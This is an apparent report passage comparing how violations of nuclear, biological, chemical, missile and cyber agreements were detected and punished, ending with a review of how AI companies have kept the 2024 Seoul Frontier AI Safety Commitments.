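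On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the referral. Both had voted for the 2006 referral.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, and that inspectors have not been able to visit the bombed sites since. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which France's ambassador to the UN said was enough for about ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where that uranium is. In November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared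 material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That statement is not a finding that Iran is building a bomb, but it means the IAEA can no longer give the assurance that safeguards exist to provide.

Iran's ambassador argues that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Western governments answer that nothing technical prevents access, and the United States points out that inspectors have kept working in Ukraine throughout the war there. The IAEA holds that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards. The IAEA has the better legal case, but Iran has a practical reason to hesitate, since inspectors who locate the uranium would also reveal its location to the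 world. The trade-off between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is especially sharp for a country under attack.

Iran remains in the NPT. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving it, as reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Parliament is ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decides to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

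### Iraq and Libya: disarmed after cheating

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued enrichment in secret while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, some of them close to the hidden work. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Some experts have since concluded that Iraq may have been less than a year from a first test, according to Bressler's CSIS essay on whether the NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds that the failure led the IAEA to look for undeclared sites as well as check declared ones, and to draft an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

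Under a Council resolution, inspectors then dismantled the programme. Iraq kept obstructing them, and they left in 1998. When inspectors returned in late 2002, they found no evidence of an active weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspection had worked, but Iraq's record of lying made its true statements hard to believe, and some American officials wanted a change of government whatever the inspectors found.

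Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. It was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States when they intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts in October 2003. In December it renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and British, American and IAEA teams removed or secured the equipment within months. The IAEA Board reported Libya's past breaches to the UN Security Council, but only for information, and it praised Libya's cooperation.

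The United States lifted most of its sanctions, so Libya received much of what it had bargained for. In 2011, however, NATO countries intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi. During the bombing, North Korea's government said that disarming had left Libya open to attack. NATO intervened over the treatment of civilians, not over nuclear weapons, but that distinction may not reassure a leader deciding whether to disarm.

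### Taiwan and South Korea: stopped by an ally

Taiwan began secret nuclear weapons work after China's first test in 1964. By the mid-1970s American intelligence and IAEA inspectors had both found suspicious activity. Taiwan promised in 1976 not to separate plutonium, but its scientists later began building another facility that could do so. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in the programme who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. The American government then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor. Neither the IAEA Board of Governors nor the UN Security Council imposed a penalty. A private American threat was enough because Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons, nuclear fuel and protection from China.

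South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country. He planned to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials threatened to block loans for a power reactor and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the plant in early 1976.

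In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the UN Security Council. Leniency was reasonable because the quantities were very small and the government had itself reported the enrichment. But the Board's 35 member governments decide referrals on political as well as technical grounds, and South Korea's alliance with the United States probably helped.

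Security guarantees alone don't explain why Taiwan and South Korea stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Potter cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who found that American and Soviet commitments did not persuade North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan to renounce the bomb. The United States made its support for Taiwan and South Korea conditional and was prepared to withdraw it.

### India, Pakistan and Israel: outside the treaty

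India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they couldn't break it, and any penalties they faced came from other laws or from the wider norm. India lost the most trade. It made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and it defended the test as a peaceful explosion. Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. India's nuclear power programme was short of fuel and technology for decades. When India tested again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, but it lifted most of them by late 2001, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction.

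The United States eased its penalties on Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help. It cut aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It cut aid again in 1990, soon after Soviet troops had left. It added sanctions when Pakistan tested in 1998, and lifted most of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan. Pakistan's leaders had good reason to expect that a penalty would last only until the United States needed them again. The failure to stop Pakistan's programme also helped those of Iran, Libya and North Korea, which Khan supplied.

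Israel has faced almost no penalty for its nuclear weapons. Declassified documents suggest that in 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the NPT, and Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons. Israel can't buy most civilian nuclear technology, but American military aid continued. The norm may still be a reason for Israel's secrecy, because secrecy spared the United States from having to punish an ally or openly accept its bomb.

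### What separated compliance from defiance

Nine cases can't isolate the influence of any one factor, especially as several factors usually changed together. Dependence on the enforcer fits the record best, as Nicholas Miller's research on sanctions would predict. Taiwan and South Korea, which gave up their weapons programmes, depended on the United States, while North Korea had little American trade or aid to lose. North Korea depends heavily on China, but China has feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear weapons, and leverage matters only if the government that has it is willing to use it. An AI company that rents its computers in the enforcing country is in a position more like Taiwan's, while a developer backed by a rival power is not.

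Agreement among the great powers made the penalties larger but did not guarantee success. Between 2006 and 2017, Russia and China voted for UN Security Council sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Iran negotiated, while North Korea kept testing. Britain now accuses Russia of helping both countries evade sanctions and of using Iranian-designed drones and North Korean missiles in Ukraine. If that is right, a permanent member of the Council is buying military technology from the states it is supposed to police. Inspectors gained legal powers after 1991, but the Council has become less willing to act on their findings since 2017.

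On-site inspections restrained the activities they covered. North Korea did not separate plutonium at Yongbyon while monitors were there, and Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal under the closest monitoring it had ever accepted. But North Korea's uranium enrichment shows that a state can respect a limit at one site while pursuing the same aim elsewhere.

Whether the other side kept its part mattered too, and the deterrence condition needs a new term to show why. Let P be the chance of a penalty if the state cheats, as before, and q the chance that it suffers the same penalty even if it complies. The threat then deters only if

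(P − q) × C > G.

Suppose a state would gain 30 by cheating and would then face an 80% chance of a penalty of 100. If it would be safe by complying, cheating adds 80 to its expected losses, so it complies. If it thinks there is a 60% chance of the same penalty even if it complies, cheating adds only 20, so it cheats. The American exit from the Iran deal, the invasion of a disarmed Iraq and the fall of Gaddafi all gave other governments reasons to think they were more likely to be punished despite complying. North Korea's breach, its secret enrichment, similarly gave Americans a reason to doubt that concessions would lead to restraint.

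### Did the regime succeed?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although Bressler's CSIS essay notes that dozens could build them. Potter points out that American intelligence estimated in 1957 that Sweden would have its first weapons by about 1961. He also notes that South Africa dismantled its arsenal. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT and later built a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal before testing one. On this reading, the treaty made getting a bomb slow, risky and unusual despite weak enforcement.

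Sceptics reply that most states had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. According to Potter, Solingen found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had mostly chosen to remain non-nuclear before they ratified the NPT, and that governments seeking foreign trade and investment were less likely to pursue the bomb. Potter himself found that the treaty mattered less in Ukraine than economic crisis and access to foreign money. Belarus's leader was a physicist who considered the weapons immoral and saw little use for them.

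Alliances and cost probably explain much of the low number. But South Korea ratified the NPT during the same American campaign that stopped its bomb programme, which makes it harder to argue that it had already decided against the bomb. The treaty and the alliance also worked together in Taiwan, where IAEA inspectors gave the United States evidence to act on. In statistical work reviewed by Potter, Philipp Bleek found that NPT members start weapons programmes as often as other states but finish them less often. That pattern fits Iraq, Libya and, so far, Iran. Without the treaty, their programmes would have broken no general rule, and governments that wanted to stop them would have had a weaker case for asking other countries to help.

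If Iran left the NPT, it would be only the second state to announce its withdrawal. Potter argued in 2010 that one more departure would not bring down the regime, and his argument may still hold, since most members forgo nuclear weapons for reasons that have little to do with Iran. The argument is more doubtful for Iran's neighbours. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb. But Saudi Arabia relies on the United States for much of its defence, so his decision might depend, as decisions in Taipei and Seoul did, on what the United States threatened to withhold.

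## Chemical, biological, missile and cyber agreements: violations and responses

The nuclear regime has inspectors and can rely on the Security Council to impose sanctions. Agreements on biological weapons, chemical weapons, missiles and hacking have ranged from having permanent inspectors to having no checks at all. Moscow accepted rules in all four fields, and other governments have accused it of breaking them in each, so we can compare how one state behaved under different arrangements.

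### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention did not provide for on-site inspection because the Soviet Union would not consider it until the mid-1980s.

At about the same time, Soviet leaders approved a much larger weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and found they could best get it by promising the army new weapons. The result was Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but worked for the Ministry of Defence. The expanded programme turned 15 disease agents into weapons, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and several livestock diseases.

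*Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg 1996) reports that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Its plants also made civilian products, and outsiders do not know how many of the staff worked on weapons. Even so, Leitenberg judges that the whole Soviet effort was at least ten times the size of the American programme at its peak in the late 1960s.

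Leitenberg quotes Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, on why Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Shevchenko said the foreign minister wanted the propaganda benefit, and the military told him to go ahead, because "without international controls, who would know anyway?" This is one man's recollection, but it fits the deterrence condition, because the military saw almost no chance of detection.

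Soviet intelligence apparently did not believe that the United States had closed its own programme. Zilinskas thinks supporters of the Soviet programme used this suspicion to win over doubters in the General Staff. Inspections might therefore have made Soviet cheating harder and helped the United States prove that it was complying.

Neither explanation accounts for how long the programme lasted. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union agreed to give up missiles and tanks of far greater military value, but kept hiding its biological weapons. Leitenberg found no satisfactory reason for this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, he and Zilinskas later wrote a 900-page history of the programme but still could not settle whom the weapons were for.

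**The Sverdlovsk outbreak**

In early April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. Workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and not replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. At least 66 people died. People fell ill up to 4 kilometres away and animals up to 50 kilometres away (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016, *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*).

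Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. But eating infected meat causes anthrax in the gut, and the Sverdlovsk victims had inhaled the bacterium, which rarely happens naturally. Sahl and colleagues later recovered its DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. The DNA was consistent with a natural Russian strain and had no trace of genetic engineering, which indicates how the plant's anthrax originated but not what the army meant to do with it.

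Other governments thus had good reason to suspect a breach within a year of the accident, but they organised no joint response. From 1984, in annual US reports, the United States accused the Soviet Union of non-compliance. The convention allows members to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

**Why the follow-up visits failed**

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that any programme existed but invited a joint British and American team to visit. The British microbiologist David Kelly (2002), who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement*.

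The two sides spent months negotiating which sites the team would see and for how long, which gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up. At one of the four institutes the team visited in January 1991, officials cited quarantine rules to keep it out of the plague laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts claimed that milling machines in Pasechnik's old institute were for grinding salt.

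In January 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged what he called a "lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned the work by decree. The United States had some leverage because Congress had tied funding for dismantling Russian weapons to progress towards compliance. But the decree had limited effect on the people who ran the programme. The military directorate in charge claimed that all weapons work had stopped in 1975. It then changed its name, kept its staff and appointed the general who had led the programme since 1985 as its head. Two more defectors, in 1992 and 1993, said offensive work had continued.

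In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open any non-military biological site at any time, and to negotiate access to military ones. The minister Tony Lloyd later told the UK Parliament that British and American officials had visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994, and that Russian officials had visited three American sites and a British one. The agreement also provided for six working groups, but according to Lloyd the three governments set up only one, which met twice.

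On the four Russian visits, the hosts defined each site by its legal boundary, so the team had to give up a visit somewhere else to enter an adjoining building. The team still found large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing germs in aerosol form, and space for equipment to fill weapons. Kelly thought this confirmed the intelligence about work after 1975 but conceded that there was no "smoking gun". Vaccine and weapons plants use much of the same equipment, and Russia never gave a full account of its past work that inspectors could compare with what they saw.

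Russia also insisted on equal access to Western sites, which shifted attention away from its own conduct. The drug company Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and admitted the Russian visitors to two of its American sites only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. According to Kelly, the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in July 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. A government that negotiated mutual inspections of AI laboratories could face similar resistance from its own companies.

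Russia never opened its military sites. Western leaders also wanted Yeltsin's cooperation on other matters, and Kelly thinks all three governments lost the will to continue. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have not recovered. At a review conference in late 2001, the United States accused several countries of cheating. Less than two hours before the scheduled end, it proposed to terminate the group that had been negotiating the inspection protocol. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, points out that the American accusations strengthened the case for inspections, which could have tested them. In April 2002 the American government declined to certify that Russia was complying. This was the only penalty available to the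 United States, and it held up the money for making Russian weapons safe.

After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials retracted Yeltsin's admission and said that the Soviet programme had always been defensive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* records that Russia denies having any biological weapons or illegal research today. The United States maintains that the offensive programme continues. Nobody outside Russia can settle the question while the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

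### Chemical weapons: inspectors, majorities and a veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all Russian or American, and inspectors verified their destruction. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, though the final deadline was 2012. Other members tolerated the delays because both countries were visibly working through a difficult and expensive task. Dando and Whitby (2025) observe that the challenge now is to stop such weapons from coming back.

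**Syria**

In August 2013 sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States estimated that more than 1,400 had died, blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Russia, his ally, then arranged for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation had shipped them out of the country by June 2014. That was a considerable success with a government that had denied having such weapons until the previous year. It took a threat of force, pressure from an ally and inspectors to check the result.

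But Syria had not declared everything, and it soon began to drop chlorine from helicopters. Chlorine has many legal uses, so Syria could keep it, but the convention bans it as a weapon. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. By early 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, had counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, and Russia argued that rebels had staged the incidents or carried them out.

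At first the OPCW's investigators could determine only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the one on Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for others. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 in the OPCW, where no country has a veto, to let the organisation identify the culprits itself.

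By early 2023 the two teams had attributed nine attacks to the Syrian government, fewer than 3% of the institute's count. They required stronger proof than an outside tally does, and often could not visit the attack sites. They were also slow. The OPCW's team did not blame the government for the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, until January 2023.

In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, the first time they had done this to any member. The suspension probably did little to protect Syrians, because most of the known attacks had taken place before 2019. By then the government had retaken much of the country, and American, British and French forces had struck its chemical sites. The strikes did not stop the attacks immediately. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack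 on Khan Shaykhun, but the attack on Douma came a year later.

The OPCW gained real access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited it in. Its officials have said that more than 100 sites may have been part of the chemical programme, several times the number that Assad had declared.

**Russia**

In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A British woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. The OPCW confirmed the substance's identity but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. Russia denied involvement and accused Britain of withholding evidence and staging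 a provocation.

Two years later, laboratories in several countries found a Novichok agent in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. The convention allows tear gas for policing but not for warfare. The OPCW has since found tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front, again without naming a culprit. Russia rejects these charges and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

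The consequences inside the OPCW were mild. Members explicitly added Novichok agents to the convention's list of banned chemicals in 2019. In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the 41-member Executive Council, and it failed again a year later, though it still votes in the full conference. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country, but no member is known to have used this right, even after Salisbury. A small laboratory is easy to empty, and an inspection that found nothing would have helped Russia.

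The convention has therefore mostly worked as its members intended for large stockpiles, but it has been much less effective against small, undeclared quantities and violators with powerful allies.

### Missiles and warheads: leaving as a penalty

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres by 1991. Each side inspected the other until 2001, when the inspection period set by the treaty ended.

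In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. The treaty allowed tests at longer ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was for use at sea or in the air. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that they thought Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. They believed that these tests, each of which looked legal alone, had helped Russia develop a mobile missile that could fly a banned distance.

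Russia denied this, saying that the missile's range was at most 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container to journalists and foreign officers. NATO governments did not attend, because they could not tell from a container how far the missile would fly. Russia also accused the United States of breaching the treaty with target missiles used to test US defences, armed drones, and missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

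Russia's complaint about the launchers was its most substantial. The United States answered that the version in Romania lacked the equipment to fire cruise missiles, but Russia had no right to inspect it. Just over two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test showed that Russia's worry had some technical basis, though it did not prove a breach, because the launcher was not the one in Romania.

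Before leaving the treaty, the United States raised the missile with Russia in private from 2013, called meetings of the treaty's commission and, in December 2017, restricted trade with two Russian companies that had worked on it. Russia kept the missile. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice, and the treaty ended in August, about eleven years after the suspected tests began. The United States also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built hundreds of missiles of the kind it banned.

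Iklé distinguished between restoring the balance and punishing the violator. By leaving the INF Treaty, the United States regained the right to build the same kind of missile, but Russia kept the missiles it had deployed. Leaving a treaty hurts the violator only as much as the violator still values the treaty. Suppose a banned missile is worth 15 to a state and the treaty is worth 20. If discovery is certain to end the treaty, the state will not build the missile. If the treaty's value to it falls to 10, the same threat will no longer deter it. Putin complained in 2007 that the INF Treaty no longer served Russia's interests, since several of its neighbours were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have, so losing the treaty may not have troubled him much.

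**New START**

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. The United States denied this and in January 2023 found Russia in non-compliance.

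The next month Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said the United States was seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Russia had also complained for years that it could not confirm the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes to non-nuclear use. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

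The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) treats the suspension as legally invalid and counts the missing inspections and data as violations. An American report quoted in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* describes "significant gaps" in what the United States could monitor. These are the findings of one party to the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition of the State Department report for offering little evidence. Some of the evidence may be secret, in which case outsiders have to trust the American account.

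The numerical limits seem to have mostly held after inspections stopped. American officials thought Russia might at times have exceeded the warhead limit, but only by a small number. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. A large Russian increase would also have encouraged an American one.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but Trump declined and said he wanted a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). American officials have accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denies. Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear tests "on an equal basis".

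The United States and Russia have repeatedly responded to an alleged treaty breach by withdrawing the same benefit from the other side. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia followed in 2021. Both countries have few other ways to respond, because each can veto Security Council action and neither can safely use force against the other. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States had also already imposed most of the sanctions it was willing to use. The remaining option is to withhold the treaty's benefits or leave it.

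In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, the United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its pressure worked because Soviet leaders wanted further agreements. By 2019, neither Russia nor the United States had a new treaty in prospect that it badly wanted.

### Cyber: a pledge under threat of sanctions

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying on governments. It had no inspectors or penalties, but the United States had shown that it might impose penalties itself. In 2014 it had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American firms, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, U.S. officials indicated that they were preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

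The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. In June 2016 it reported that they were breaking into fewer than ten networks a month, down from about 60 in early 2013. But the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and the American charges.

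The earlier decline makes it difficult to say how much the pledge added. In a hypothetical case, intrusions fall from 60 a month to 20 in the 30 months before the pledge, and then to 8 in the next eight months. If they had kept falling by the same percentage each month, they would have reached about 15 without the pledge. The pledge could then account for at most 7 of the drop of 12 after it was signed, and for none of the earlier drop of 40.

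FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected. Some hackers may have become better at hiding, or work may have passed from the army to the more skilful Ministry of State Security. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that within weeks of the announcement, hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies. Still, the decline was probably real, because several security companies and American officials saw one at the time.

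The fall in Chinese hacking did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the pledge. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets for the Ministry of State Security in a campaign that had run until that year. China denied the charges and called the United States the largest cyber-spy. The trade war had begun that summer, and the United States had cited cyber theft as one reason for its tariffs. China may have decided that it would face penalties whatever it did, or hacking may have recovered once the army's reorganisation was complete. The public evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

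**The UN norms**

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply. On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage. Russia denies responsibility for both.

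American agencies have said since 2023 that Chinese hackers are hiding in American power, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt those networks in a war. China denies this. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed similar code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure does not cover code that has not yet caused damage.

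Governments have responded to cyberattacks with joint accusations, criminal charges and sanctions on individuals. They now attribute attacks publicly faster and more often, but most of the officers charged stay out of reach because they never leave the country that employed them. Still, no state has rejected the cyber norms, which are easy to endorse because a state can also deny any breach. UN members endorsed them again in 2021, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum to discuss them.

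### One violator under different rules

| Field | Inspection | Attribution | Main penalties | Conduct after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | None under the treaty; a few negotiated visits | Suspicion from 1979, then defectors from 1989 | Conditions on American aid | Russia admitted the programme in 1992, then retracted; military sites still closed |
| Chemical | Routine at declared sites | International teams for Syria; mostly governments for Russia | Air strikes, sanctions, expulsions, lost votes or seats | Syria gave up its declared arsenal but continued attacks; new charges against Russia |
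| Missiles and warheads | On site until 2001 (INF) and 2020 (New START) | National intelligence, which the accused disputed | End of the agreement | Russia kept the missile; no large known excess of warheads |
| Cyber | None | Security companies and intelligence agencies | Criminal charges, sanctions, tariffs | Chinese theft fell for a time, then resumed by the American account |

Moscow's compliance varied by agreement, even under the same leaders. From 1988 to 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles in front of American inspectors while hiding Biopreparat from them. In February 2018 Russia met New START's limits on schedule, with inspections under way. The United States was then accusing it of deploying a missile banned by the INF Treaty, whose inspections had ended 17 years earlier. The United States still extended New START in 2021, so its government evidently did not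 think that a breach of one treaty made another with the same country worthless.

This pattern is what we would expect if inspection matters more to compliance than a state's general honesty does. But a germ laboratory is also much easier to hide than a missile silo, and states are more willing to accept inspection of things they could not hide anyway. Some of the compliance that seems to result from inspection may therefore be due to the missiles' size.

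Better attribution made some response possible but seldom determined how strong it was. The OPCW's members could name Syria as responsible for chemical attacks once they had moved the decision to a body where no state had a veto, but they could only take away its vote. Britain blamed Russia eight days after the Salisbury poisoning, and its allies expelled diplomats within the month, but the expulsions did not prevent later accusations against Russia.

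Known violators changed their conduct most when another government could give or withhold something they wanted. Syria wanted to avoid air strikes, Yeltsin needed American money, and Xi wanted to avoid sanctions before a state visit. In each case the violator changed only partly, then regressed or stopped making progress as the pressure eased. Pressure on Taiwan worked better because the United States maintained both its support and its threat to withdraw that support for decades.

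A violator that wants others to trust it again also has to account for its past. In 2002, Kelly compared Russia with Iraq. Both had denied everything until a defector exposed them, then admitted part of it. He thought it remotely possible that both had ended their programmes, but neither had disclosed enough for anyone to be sure. Iraq turned out to have ended its programme.

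## How AI companies have kept their safety pledges

AI companies have made joint safety promises only since 2023, but they publish enough about their work for outsiders to check whether they have kept some of those promises. The most specific promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government (2024), which secured the pledge with South Korea, noted that the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates as well as American ones.

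### What the Seoul pledge requires

According to AGORA's copy of the text, each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, check whether its models have reached them, and explain how it will keep risks below them. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies also promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

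Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests show that its newest model has that ability. The company may add filters, restrict who can use the model and test it again. If people still get past the filters, the pledge forbids releasing the model. If thieves could also steal the model and remove its filters, the company may have to stop developing it.

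The companies kept a good deal of freedom, however. They set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They promised to report what their models can and can't do, but set no deadline. A company could therefore lower its standard, or publish its test results months after a release, without clearly breaking the pledge.

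### Who published a framework

The framework requirement was the only one with a deadline, 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen companies had missed some part of the pledge by then. It gave its highest grade, a B−, to Anthropic and an F to six companies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites the group's tracker as showing six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six falling short.

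The companies' record looks better if we simply count documents. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, included frameworks from nine of the sixteen original signatories and a draft from xAI. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the pledge and xAI had replaced its draft. The list then included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, ten of them from the original group. Of the other six original signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published nothing that qualified.

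A published framework may also leave out what the pledge requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six of the original sixteen signatories had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. This test is slightly strict, because the Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, but ten of the sixteen had probably not written down the central promise in full about nineteen months after making it.

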